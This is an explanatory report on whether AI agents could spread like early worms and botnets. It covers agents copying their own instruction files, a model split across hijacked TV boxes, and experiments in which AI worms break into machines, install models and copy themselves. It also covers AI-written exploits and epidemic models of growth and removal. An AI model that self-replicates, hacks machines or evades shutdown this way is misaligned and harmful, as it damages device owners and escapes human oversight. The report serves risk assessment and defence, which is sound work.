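A conspicuous network can still spread widely if the response comes too late, as Slammer did. Its traffic knocked whole sites offline and contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Many network operators were blocking its packets within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. A network that needs 45 minutes for each copy would leave people far more time to react than Slammer did, provided that someone noticed the first copies.

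### Agents that copy only their instructions

Some AI agents could spread without copying a model. A typical one runs on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026. Anyone can download the harness, and the model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Agents differ from one another in a few text files that hold their instructions and memories, about 50 kilobytes in total for each agent. AI safety writers use the term *personality self-replicator* for an agent that copies these files to a new machine and starts itself there.

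With a payload that small, connection speed hardly matters. A dial-up modem could have sent the files in 12 seconds, half the time it needed for the 100-kilobyte bot. This is a version of the provider-directed arrangement, though the new machine may be a rented server instead of a hijacked one.

People who take the danger seriously argue that agents copying only their own files and using a hosted model could spread sooner than networks that carry their own weights. Copying a few text files and starting a program is easy for current agents, while the strongest models are very large and their developers guard the weights. The copied agent would still have the full ability of a leading hosted model, which no home computer could run. It could also edit its own files, and any edited versions that spread better would become more common, much as in biological evolution. Those who make this argument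 expect the harm at first to resemble that of ordinary computer viruses, mainly fraud, spam and wasted computing power, and they do not regard it as a likely threat to humanity's survival.

The main objection is that each copy, once it arrived, would need a machine to run on and access to a hosted model, and somebody has to pay for both. Sceptics argued in early 2026 that only the most expensive models could keep an agent working for long, and that agents struggled even to open accounts on websites that test whether a visitor is human. They also found that agents were passive in practice and often asked permission before doing anything important. Some of this may already be out of date, since it describes only the agents of that time. The need for money is more lasting, although an agent might earn or steal it.

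People also disagree about how easily companies could shut such agents down. Model providers can refuse their requests, hosting companies can close their servers, and payment firms can cut off their funds. Optimists argue that a population of similar agents would be recognisable in the providers' records. Others reply that providers together process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and that an agent's requests may look like anyone else's. An agent that lost its account could also move to another provider.

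If only a few companies offer a good enough model, they could stop most of these agents by cooperating. Open-weight models weaken that control, because any company with the hardware can host one. An agent using such a model would have more hosts to choose from but would still depend on one of them. Without a host, it would have to run the model on machines it had taken over, and those machines would then need the gigabytes of weights.

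## What a hijacked home device can compute

An early bot needed almost no computing power. It kept a chat connection open and sent packets on command, which any PC that could browse the web could do. A language model does billions of calculations for every token it writes, and it needs gigabytes of memory to run at a useful speed. Computing power and memory did not limit the first botnets, so their history offers little evidence about how they would limit AI networks. Volunteer computing, in which people lend their home computers to scientists, is a closer precedent.

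### Volunteers with modems

In 1999 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released SETI@home, a screen saver that searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Whenever a PC was idle, the program downloaded about 100 seconds of recording, analysed it and sent back the result. It was running on 200,000 PCs within a month and on a million by 2001. *Seti@home*, a 2002 article on the project, calls it the "largest computation ever". *Searching for E.T. and the Cure for Cancer* (Anderson, 2006) puts the eventual number of participants at nearly six million.

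Most of the early volunteers must have used modems, since American homes with dial-up outnumbered those with broadband by about eleven to one in June 2000. Slow connections were enough because each piece of data was small and took a PC far longer to analyse than to download. The pieces were also independent, so switching off a PC delayed only the piece it was working on, and the project could send that piece to somebody else.

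In SETI@home, home computers did heavy work for strangers years before most homes had broadband. The project's leader, David Anderson, argued in CERN Courier's *Going public* (2004) that most of the world's computing power was by then in hundreds of millions of PCs and game consoles. But the work had to come in independent pieces. When a language model is split across several machines, their work isn't independent, because each token has to pass through all the model's layers in order. Every machine that holds some of the layers therefore has to help produce every token. The model also can't start on the next token until it has finished the last one, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

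### One model on fifteen TV boxes

For *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested how well a split model works on cheap hardware. They wanted to know whether AI could spread across household gadgets, which are often badly secured. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, for about $55 apiece. They then ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, which was too large for any single box. Each box stored a few of the layers and passed its results to the next.

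The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or one token about every 2.6 seconds. That is far too slow for conversation but workable for a program that runs unattended. 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that each box can start only when the one before it has finished. When the boxes are writing a single piece of text, only one works at a time and the other fourteen are idle.

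The boxes were also all on one local network, according to 新智元's *Anthropic惊人预警* (2026). Hijacked boxes would be in different homes, and 差评 expects slow connections and dropouts to make performance worse. But slow connections might add little time. If each of the 15 transfers needed for a token took an extra 30 milliseconds, a plausible delay between homes in the same country, a token would take 3.0 seconds instead of 2.6.

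Dropouts are a more serious problem, because a split model stops when one box disappears and can't resume until something replaces the missing part. SETI@home lost very little when a PC disappeared. If each box were available 95 percent of the time, and the boxes failed independently, all fifteen would be available at once only 46 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, the figure would be 86 percent. Spare boxes holding the same layers could fill in, but then each copy of the model would need more than fifteen boxes.

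Splitting a model across TV boxes is also a poor use of money for anyone who can choose their hardware. The 15 boxes cost about $825. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, ran the same model on a second-hand server from about 2013, which cost under $300 and had no GPU. The server generated 5.2 tokens a second, 13 times as fast as the boxes. But an attacker doesn't pay for hijacked hardware, and there are far more badly secured TV boxes than old home servers.

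### How long a copy takes

Speed matters because an AI replicator has to work out how to install itself on each unfamiliar machine. It reads error messages, chooses software that suits the hardware and tries again when something fails. If we assume that making one copy takes 100,000 tokens, generating them at 0.39 tokens a second would take about three days.

The table compares this with the time on Findley's server and on a small computer that Saxton (2026) used to test a much weaker model in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

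| Hardware | Model | Tokens written per second | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 TV boxes | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 0.39 | 3 days |
| One server from about 2013 | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 5.2 | 5.3 hours |
| One single-board computer with 4 GB | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 13 | 2.1 hours |

These times are overestimates if many of the 100,000 tokens are text the model only reads, such as the output of commands it runs, because Findley's server and Saxton's computer both read about three times as fast as they wrote.

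爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) reports Zhou and Freeman's own estimate, which combines the speed of the real boxes with the amount of computing that a 9-billion-parameter model used to set up another model. One set-up would take the boxes between 28 and 51 hours. At 0.39 tokens a second, they could write between 39,000 and 72,000 tokens in that time, so the assumed 100,000 is a little high but the right order of magnitude. Sending the weights between homes adds less than an hour for a model of this size. Zhou and Freeman expect such a network to take days to double in size, whereas Code Red doubled in 37 minutes.

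More boxes could run more copies of the model, but wouldn't make any single copy faster. Zhou and Freeman used the example of Kimwolf, a botnet that had more than 2 million devices at its peak, most of them TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, it could have run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. They estimate that the copies' total output would match that of about 40 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre GPUs. 差评 objects that 40 GPUs with fast links between them can all work on one large model, which 2 million scattered boxes can't do.

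That objection applies to running one very capable model. Copies wouldn't need to cooperate closely to spread, because each could look for its own targets. This is the same independence that made SETI@home work, although each copy would still need days for a task that takes a long series of steps.

A replicator might also avoid much of this reasoning by reusing a method that worked. The 28 to 51 hours are for a model that works out the set-up itself. Millions of TV boxes are of a few common types, so a method that worked on one could work on the next with little further reasoning. The network would then spread more like an ordinary worm and would need the model mainly for unfamiliar types of device.

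### From running a model to spreading one

爱范儿 describes four steps a replicator must complete. It has to find a device, gain control of it, get a model running there and continue from the new device. Zhou and Freeman's tests concentrated on getting a model running, a step people may underestimate. A worm with fixed code either runs on a machine or doesn't, but software for running models has to match each machine's chips, drivers and operating system.

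The test used Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. It had to get a model running on nine types of hardware, ranging from the Jetson Nano, a small hobbyist computer, to Macs and the RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. It succeeded on eight. According to 差评, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of similar size, so the test measured Qwen's ability to set up software more than its ability to copy itself.

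Small models often got stuck repeating the same mistake, so Zhou and Freeman periodically replaced the model with a fresh copy, which received the previous copy's files and short notes on what had failed. Success rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent after six generations, without further training. An increase from 45 to 84 percent would cut the average number of attempts per success from 2.2 to 1.2. Letting the small models query a much stronger model for help made little difference, because they often couldn't formulate a useful question.

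In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested the whole sequence. They set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, placed an AI worm on one and told it to spread. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials. 差评 reports 39 successful set-ups out of 40, so the worm must have missed only one device in the remaining trial. Qwen3.5-9B and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma failed this test, although they could do many of the individual steps.

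GLM-5.2, the model that could spread, is far too large for a TV box, and the model it installed on the emulated devices was again Llama 3.1 8B. The models small enough to fit on the devices could not spread. The devices were also cloud computers, almost certainly much faster than a $55 box. Nobody has yet run the full sequence on real boxes, and Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

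The experimenters had also removed password and login requirements from the target devices. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, emphasized this in a post that Nolan quotes. Kurtzer added that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs and that the programs were instructed to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline."

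Kurtzer's criticism of the headline is right if the headline means that small models can already spread by themselves across household devices. The objection that the worm was ordered to spread is weaker. It matters to someone who worries that an AI system might start copying itself unprompted, but a criminal who wanted a botnet would give the same orders. Because the devices had no passwords, the result is an upper bound on how well the worm would spread, as Zhou and Freeman accept, but the lack of passwords has little bearing on whether the devices have enough computing power.

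A small model did better in the Palisade experiment. Palisade Research reports that Qwen3.6-27B broke into another machine and set up a working copy of itself in 33 percent of attempts. It has about as many parameters as the Gemma model that failed Zhou and Freeman's test. But Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen uses all 27 billion, so Qwen does roughly seven times as much calculation per token. Palisade ran Qwen on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with far more power than 15 TV boxes. Palisade's agents also did not have to cope with unfamiliar household devices. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model of this size can sometimes break into a machine and copy itself there if it has a good GPU to run on.

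### Home machines that can run a model alone

A home computer with enough memory avoids the problems of splitting a model. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and one with 26 or 27 billion takes up 13 or 14. The smaller model fits on 8-gigabyte gaming cards, which have been on sale for about a decade. The larger models fit comfortably on a 24-gigabyte card such as the RTX 4090, or in the memory of a well-equipped laptop.

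Programmers keep reducing the memory that a model needs. *turbo-fieldfare*, by the developer drumih, runs the 26-billion-parameter Gemma in about 2 gigabytes of memory on any MacBook with an M-series chip. Apple has sold these laptops since late 2020, so millions of homes must have one.

Phones can run only smaller models. The smallest Gemma 4 model is about 2.6 gigabytes and needs a phone with at least 6 gigabytes of memory (Mayol, 2026, *Gemma on Android*). Google has adapted this model to the chips in its Pixel 10 phones so that apps can work offline (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*). A model of that size is much weaker than the ones that failed to spread in Zhou and Freeman's test.

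Saxton's experiment shows how limited the cheapest devices are. The small computer that controls Saxton's lights ran a 1-billion-parameter model at a good speed while doing its normal work. The model followed simple rules most of the time. But when Saxton gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others, it produced a command to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. A 4-billion-parameter version might have done better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes and the computer had only 3 free.

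The number of homes with a machine that could run a capable model on its own is much less certain than the number with broadband in 2001, when surveys asked people directly. But an attacker needs few such machines. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so if one in a hundred had a suitable computer, there would be 1.3 million of them. Attackers in 2001 were content with a few hundred bots on cable connections.

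Many of these machines would be switched off for most of the day. A gaming PC that is on for two hours each evening is about as inconvenient for an attacker as a dial-up PC was, even with a good connection. Its owner may also notice poor game performance or loud fans, because a model uses much of the memory and processing power that a game needs. A TV box or an old server is less powerful but more likely to stay on unattended.

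### Whether computing power is the new broadband

The computing power of home devices is a closer parallel to broadband in the early botnet era than today's connection speeds are, because it determines which homes would be worth hijacking. People also buy it for their own reasons, as they did broadband, and attackers benefit. Phone makers now advertise the ability to run AI without the cloud, and each new generation of phones and laptops will add machines that can run a model.

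The comparison fails because an AI replicator's hardware requirements are falling, so a home can become useful to it without new equipment. A home with dial-up in 2001 stayed that way until someone installed a faster line, and upgrading a whole country took years. Findley's server is about thirteen years old, and it can run a capable model today because Google released one that suits it and programmers wrote software for old processors.

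Small models are improving quickly. Zhou and Freeman found that they gain 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and on that basis expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Google's own tests showed Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters outperforming the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks, which implies that the same scores now require less than half as much memory. These benchmarks cover science questions, general knowledge and reading documents, so they are only a rough guide to whether a model can set itself up on an unfamiliar device.

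If small open-weight models keep improving, a single new release could make a very large number of existing home computers capable of running a self-spreading AI within days. Broadband adoption had no equivalent jump. Tracking household purchases, which rose as broadband spread, could miss this change because people already own the computers. Tracking the size and ability of the best small open-weight models would give earlier warning.

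A network's speed would still depend on its hardware. Zhou and Freeman estimate that it would take about 50,000 TV boxes to match one H100, so an attacker who mainly wanted computing power would still start with a company's GPU server. The boxes would be attractive because they are harder to shut down. A company can switch off its server once it finds the intruder, but somebody would have to find and clean the boxes one home at a time.

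## Getting into the next machine

Code Red could enter a computer only through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. It still spread widely because hundreds of thousands of machines had that flaw, but it could not infect a machine whose owner had installed the patch. Other early worms also relied on one or a few methods that their programmers chose before release. An AI worm could instead examine each machine and work out a way in, so a single patch would not stop it. Two research groups demonstrated this approach in 2026, though only on machines they had made easy to enter.

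### Why large worms became rare

In their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017. Thirteen had appeared by the end of 2004, and the researchers attribute most of those, some tentatively, to people working alone. Criminal groups built the next two, Storm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. The last two, both released in 2017, were WannaCry, which came from North Korea, and NotPetya, which came from Russia.

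The list comes from a dataset that includes a worm only if somebody publicly claimed it caused more than $800 million in damage. Many of those claims are unreliable. At a 2003 US congressional hearing, estimates for the Sobig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti therefore use the dataset for the trend and put little trust in its damage figures.

Eleven of the 17 worms spread at least partly by email, and most of those needed people to open an attachment. In 2003, Microsoft introduced a new email filter that was catching more than 90 percent of spam by the next year. The company also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms, and automatic patching followed in 2004. Malicious software also became more work to write. ILOVEYOU took one person about two weeks. One study that Halstead and Righetti cite found that the average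 program in its sample took about one person-month to develop in 2000 and ten in 2018.

According to Halstead and Righetti, most attackers now lack an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that uses a flaw to take control of a computer. An elite one needs no action by the user, lets the attacker run programs remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on software running on more than 10 million machines.

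Prices suggest that these exploits are very hard to write. Brokers who resell them to governments pay $1 million to $7 million each. The GovAI survey's respondents estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers work alone. If many of those hackers could write these exploits, the price would collapse. Prices have risen since 2019, which may mean that exploits have become harder to write, or just that break-ins have become more profitable.

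In a preliminary count, Halstead and Righetti found about four elite exploits that attackers used between 2020 and 2024, and about five more in 2025 alone. Governments, commercial spyware companies and one prize-winning independent researcher developed them. The true number must be higher, because a government can use an exploit for years before anyone notices.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The events of 2017 are the best test of whether a lack of exploits was the obstacle. The US National Security Agency had spent nearly a year developing an exploit called EternalBlue and then used it secretly for at least five years. Some 400 million Windows machines were vulnerable to it when Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, which it had stolen. WannaCry appeared 59 days after the patch and NotPetya 105 days after, and both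 used EternalBlue on unpatched machines.

WannaCry encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 systems in seven hours, doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, until Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the worm checked before doing damage. Hutchins gives a much higher figure, 3 to 16 million computers, probably because he counts machines that the worm reached after that address had made it harmless. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion. They scaled up the lower figure from the losses of England's health service, and for the higher one they assumed that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000.

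NotPetya began spreading from accounting software that 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used. It infected about 670,000 machines, three quarters of them in Ukraine, and made their files unrecoverable. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $10 billion, relying mainly on an academic study of companies outside Ukraine. That study found $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms that the worm hit directly and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among the companies they supplied. The total leaves out Ukrainian companies but counts sales that may have moved to competitors. A rougher calculation from a Ukrainian minister's estimate gives only $2.6 billion. Modest changes to either worm could have raised its damage to perhaps $100 billion, though security has improved since.

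Halstead and Righetti's dataset contains no major worms after 2008 except WannaCry and NotPetya, which both appeared within eleven weeks of the 2017 leak of the NSA's EternalBlue exploit. This is good evidence that attackers had been held back by the lack of a powerful exploit. But it is not clear that the leak gave both of the countries behind the worms, North Korea and Russia, something they could not have made themselves. Russia could probably already write elite exploits and may have been saving them for espionage, since using one in a worm reveals it to everybody. A leaked exploit has little secrecy left to lose. Whether the two countries could not write elite exploits or were saving them, such exploits were scarce even for governments.

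Building a worm around an exploit was not trivial either. EternalBlue was free to download while many machines were still unpatched, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang used it for a worm on the scale of WannaCry. State hackers wrote WannaCry, and even they made serious mistakes. In the GovAI survey, the median forecaster gave a typical lone professional a 7 percent chance of finishing such a worm within a year if someone else supplied the exploit. The median expert put the chance at zero. These answers assume no further improvement in AI, but a model that could write elite exploits would probably also help with the remaining work.

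NotPetya also shows that patching was already an incomplete defence in 2017. Once the worm was on one machine in a company's network, it collected passwords there and used them to enter patched machines. An organisation could therefore lose most of its machines through a single unpatched one, even if it had patched nearly all of them. The shipping company Maersk had the accounting software on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm spread from there through almost all of Maersk's systems.

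### If AI writes the exploits

AI might end the shortage of exploits without changing how worms work. Survey participants considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of lone professional hackers to write an elite exploit in three months. Under that scenario, the median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 rose from about 12 percent to 41 percent, and the median forecaster's rose from about 5 percent to 15 percent. Only 21 people took part in that round, and they disagreed widely, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

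Models have improved quickly since then. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 known flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which the company previewed in April, did so 181 times with the same flaws. When Anthropic tested Mythos on 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, it wrote demonstration exploits for 18, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

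No single exploit that Anthropic described met all four of Halstead and Righetti's criteria. Anthropic also limited its Mythos model at first to about 150 vetted organisations. Halstead and Righetti still cannot rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would give lone hackers elite exploits. They now think their survey's typical forecast of around 2030 looks late.

This research concerns worms whose code stays fixed after release. An AI model helps write the worm but is not involved after that, as in an AI-written botnet. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that adapt as they spread, but they note that such worms might become dangerous before AI can write elite exploits. An adaptive worm could instead exploit a different, weaker flaw on each machine.

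### A worm that adapts to each machine

Guan and colleagues built a worm of this kind to test whether a small model could run one. They used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU. Their isolated test network imitated a company's and had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine. The worm started on a single computer inside the network, with no information about the others.

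The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70 percent of the network) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The paper gives 73.8 percent for the machines entered, which matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses identified. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five. Because the worm sometimes changed its own code, the team checked the machines directly instead of relying on its logs.

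The worm found the right weakness in 82 percent of its attempts but gained full control in only 44 percent. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, it chose a suitable method but made a mistake in the code. It made up for this by trying again, because each new copy could attack machines that earlier copies had failed to enter. If attempts were independent, three attempts on a machine would have an 82 percent chance of getting in at least once. But the worm entered only 70 percent of the machines in a week, so some must have been much harder for it than others, and more attempts would not have helped much with those.

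The team had planted both documented software flaws and general weaknesses, such as default passwords and careless settings. Averaged over machines, the worm broke in through documented flaws 52 percent of the time and through general weaknesses 55 percent of the time. No vendor can release one patch for the general weaknesses, because each results from how somebody set up a particular machine.

Guan and colleagues tested the worm on three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent. The team supplied published information about the flaws while the worm ran, so it did not discover them itself. The result shows that a worm could start using a new flaw soon after it is disclosed, without anyone retraining the model or releasing a new version.

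A self-hosted network needs to install its model on the machines it captures, but the main runs did not test this. The team had only 30 GPUs, so the worm's copies used a shared pool of them. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent). The shared pool probably did not raise the number of machines the worm entered, but Guan and colleagues accept that it may have made the worm spread faster.

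### Breaking in and copying the model

Air and colleagues at Palisade tested fewer machines, but their agents had to copy a model's weights as well as break in. The agents broke in through a flaw in a web application. The table shows how often the models succeeded at each part, excluding runs in which they refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Gained full control of the server | Left a working copy |
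|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The best success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent between Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Opus 4 had already broken in every time, so the improvement came entirely from transferring the weights and getting the copy to run. The Claude models copied Qwen's weights because their own were out of reach on Anthropic's servers.

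The open-weight models did copy themselves, and they also got better at breaking in from one generation to the next. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model gained full control in 36 percent of runs, and its successor of the same size did so in 81 percent. The 27-billion-parameter model left a working copy in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse, or 27 percent of all runs if its 11 refusals count as failures. Refusals would not stop a determined attacker for long, because anyone with an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

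Copies could attack further servers, but less reliably. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first server, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third. With one attempt at each server, it would complete all three about one time in a thousand. A real worm could keep trying, and the 27-billion-parameter model completed a chain of three across rented servers in different countries.

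### How far the laboratory results apply

Both teams made their targets easy to enter. Each Palisade server had one simple flaw, and its web application stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The agents also received the server's address. Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that models' hacking ability is advancing separately. Guan and colleagues reply that they took their targets' weaknesses from standard lists of flaws that attackers use and mistakes that organisations make, and that such neglect is still widespread.

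These replies are convincing about the individual weaknesses but not about how common they are. On the Guan network, where every machine had a weakness, 44 percent of attempts succeeded, so the worm needed an average of 2.3 attempts per success. If only one machine in 50 had a usable weakness, it would need about 114 attempts, unless it could rule out the others quickly. Most of Code Red's attempts also failed, but each one used almost no resources, whereas an AI worm's failed attempts use up GPU time, its scarcest resource.

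Suitable GPU servers are rarer still. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have the right hardware, are reachable and have a flaw that current open-weight models can exploit. They did not test whether an agent could find such servers. Zhou and Freeman's trials did not test breaking in, because their target devices had no passwords.

The Guan network had no antivirus program, active firewall or monitoring software, and the Palisade servers had no defensive layers. Halstead and Righetti note that modern security products check for unusual behaviour as well as known malicious code, and may flag a machine that contacts many others. A worm that fails in more than half its attempts would give such products many chances to detect it.

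Guan and colleagues reply that these limits reflect the immaturity of their prototype, not the kind of threat it represents. They left out anything that would hide the worm, to avoid building a usable weapon, and they expect coding mistakes to become rarer as models improve. This is a fair defence of their narrower claim that a small model can keep a worm going by itself. But forecasters can't use the experiment to estimate how long such a worm would last on a company's network, because nothing in it could have stopped the worm. The missing defenders matter less for predictions about homes, where nobody is watching the network.

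The worm also relied heavily on software that its creators wrote, which gave the model relevant reference material and handled much of the copying. With this software, the worm started a copy on 88 percent of the machines it had entered. An attacker would have to build something similar. That takes skill, but one person could build it once and every later copy could use it. As with WannaCry, a shortage of people who can do this work could delay an outbreak even after the models are good enough.

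### Whether machines still need to share a flaw

A worm no longer needs one flaw that all its victims share. NotPetya had already used stolen passwords to enter patched machines, and the Guan worm did about as well against individual mistakes as against documented flaws. Patching a single flaw would therefore block some of an adaptive worm's routes but would not end the outbreak. Owners would have to correct many mistakes, or separate their machines so that control of one did not give access to the rest.

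Shared flaws would still make a worm much faster. The Guan worm took a week to enter 23 machines, while WannaCry infected about 230,000 in seven hours because the same attack worked on all of them. An attacker who wanted millions of home devices would therefore have good reason to look for a flaw they shared.

AI may also make shared flaws easier to exploit. Each patch reveals a flaw that nearly every user of the software still has. Halstead and Righetti think it now takes two weeks to three months for 90 percent of users of common software to install a patch. WannaCry's creators needed 59 days after the patch, by which time many owners had installed it. If a model could write an exploit within an hour of a patch's release, almost all the machines would still be vulnerable. Software companies can use the same models to find flaws before release, but Halstead and Righetti expect that benefit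 to take 6 to 12 months to appear, as new software replaces old.

The number of machines with any one flaw is therefore a poor guide to when AI networks could spread. Code Red needed a large population of identical targets, but an adaptive worm could start in a single company network where the machines are poorly maintained and otherwise have little in common.

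## How fast a network grows and what removes machines from it

A worm that can infect many kinds of machine will still die out if it loses copies faster than it makes new ones. Epidemiologists developed equations for this process in diseases in the 1920s, and security researchers later applied them to worms and botnets.

### When a network grows

A standard version of the model is:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − rI

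Here I is the number of hijacked machines, N is the number the worm can enter, and dI/dt is the change in I per day. The growth rate b is the number of machines each hijacked one adds per day while nearly all targets are still free. The factor 1 − I/N is the share of targets still free, so growth slows as they run out. The removal rate r is the share of hijacked machines that someone cleans, switches off or disconnects each day. A machine therefore stays in the network for 1/r days on average.

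At the start, I is tiny compared with N, so the equation reduces to dI/dt = (b − r)I. The network grows only if b is larger than r, and at first it doubles every 0.693/(b − r) days, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It levels off at N(1 − r/b) machines, when new infections just replace losses.

Suppose an AI network would double every three days if it never lost a machine. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a network of TV boxes would take days to double. The growth rate b is then 0.693/3, or 0.231 a day, and the outcome depends on how long machines stay in the network:

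| Average stay | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold | Share of targets held in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | None (halves every 37 days) | Never | 0% |
| 5 days | 22 days | 15 months | 13% |
| 10 days | 5.3 days | 105 days | 57% |
| 30 days | 3.5 days | 70 days | 86% |
| 100 days | 3.1 days | 62 days | 96% |

The network neither grows nor shrinks when machines stay in it for an average of 4.3 days, which is 1.44 times its doubling time without removal. This ratio is the same however fast the network spreads. Removing machines sooner delays growth most when the average stay is already close to this threshold. Cutting the average stay from 100 days to 30 delays the millionfold increase by about a week, but cutting it from 10 days to 5 delays the increase by nearly a year.

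In these figures, each copy of the model counts as one machine. In Zhou and Freeman's test, a copy needed 15 TV boxes and stopped if any of them dropped out. If each box stays for 30 days on average, a group of 15 will lose one about every two days, so a copy that couldn't recruit replacements would last well under the 4.3 days needed for the network to break even. To reach that, each box would have to stay for 65 days on average. Copies could replace lost boxes, but that would leave less time for spreading. A million copies would also need 15 million boxes.

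### Slow networks and fast ones

A network must double about 20 times to grow a millionfold. At their initial rates, Slammer would have done this in under three minutes and Code Red in about 12 hours, but neither worm had enough targets to grow that much. The AI network in the example would take 70 days if its machines lasted a month.

That would give defenders time for things they could not do against Slammer, such as studying a captured copy, agreeing on a response with Internet providers in several countries, or getting a court order. In *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, Dagon, Zou and Lee (2006) took six hours as the time security companies needed to produce a signature, the pattern antivirus software uses to recognise a new worm. In that time, Code Red could double almost ten times, while the AI network would grow by about 5 percent.

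The time is useful only after somebody has noticed the network. If it went unnoticed for ten days, it would grow sevenfold.

A network on better hardware could also grow much faster. In Palisade's test across four countries, each new copy took about 54 minutes. At that pace, a network would maintain its size if its machines lasted only 78 minutes, and organisations have typically taken days to detect an intruder. Removal would therefore do little to slow an AI network on company GPU servers, and its growth would depend mainly on how quickly it could find more servers it could enter. The Guan worm, which ran unopposed on a small network of weak machines, went from one machine to about 20 in a week, doubling about every day and a half on average.

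### What removed machines from the early botnets

Many machines left the early botnets every evening. For six months, Dagon and colleagues redirected traffic from about 50 botnets to their own server, with help from the companies that ran the botnets' domain names. The largest botnet had more than 350,000 machines. In each part of the world, the number of active machines rose and fell daily. The researchers suspected that people were turning their computers off at night, and called this "a sort of natural quarantine".

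In their model, this slows growth so much because a machine can infect another only when both are on. If half of all machines are off at any moment, new infections fall to a quarter of their usual rate. Removals fall only to half, because the model assumes that people clean only machines that are on. The AI network whose machines would last 30 days if they were always on would double every 3.5 days in that case, but every 17 days with half of them off at any moment.

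Dagon and colleagues also calculated that the hour of release matters for a worm that spreads over several hours, as Code Red did, but hardly at all for one that needs several days or less than one hour. An AI network on home devices would probably need several days to spread, so the hour at which it started would make little difference. Its growth would depend heavily on whether it used gaming PCs or devices that people never switch off.

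Cleaning a computer achieved little if the worm could immediately reinfect it. Dagon and colleagues reported that a new Windows computer often met its first infection within 20 minutes of going online, before its owner could finish installing updates. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but Microsoft left it off by default until the Service Pack 2 update in August 2004. The firewall blocked unsolicited incoming connections, which worms such as Blaster and Sasser relied on to spread.

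In the model, the firewall reduced N, the number of machines a worm could enter. It also reduced b, because each infected machine then took longer to find another it could infect. The firewall did not remove existing infections. It also did not protect people who opened a malicious attachment or visited a malicious web page, because in those cases their own computer made the connection.

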